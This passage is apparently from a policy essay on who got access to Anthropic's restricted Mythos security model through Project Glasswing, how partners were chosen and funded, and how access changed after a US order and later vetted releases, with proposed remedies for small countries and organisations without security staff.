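Yet an excluded bank also gained from the restriction, because criminals were excluded too. It also gained when the partners repaired software that everyone uses. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Their repairs to common software were a public good. When Google repairs its browser, the agency owner in Lisbon gets the repair free. But only those whom Anthropic had admitted could scan their own systems with Mythos, so nobody used it to check the booking system that a Portuguese clinic wrote for itself.

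Most of Anthropic's financial help was also for participants. It committed up to $100 million in credits for them to use the model, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, whose work benefits outsiders too. A compensation scheme would have put more of the money into helping those without access.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects the most people per organisation admitted, but it puts small countries last, because an attack on a system that served everyone in Portugal would affect only about a tenth as many. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools, and about 200 organisations had them.

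Ten days later the government's order applied to people by nationality, which has little to do with how much they need protection or how dangerous they are. Anthropic had selected organisations largely by how much damage an attack on them could do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off.

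By late November, organisations could apply instead of waiting for an invitation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version is open to security teams and life scientists who pass the company's vetting, at about a third of the preview's price. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that limit risky work. A clinic with no security staff is still unlikely to apply, or to have anyone who could fix what the model found.

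One remedy would be for the developer to give a trusted security team in every country access to the model, so that the team could scan systems for those who can't do it themselves. The United Nations has 193 members, so this would take about as many places as Project Glasswing had in June. But some governments would use the model to attack their neighbours. For organisations in those countries, the developer could run the scans itself and send each one only the fixes for its own software.
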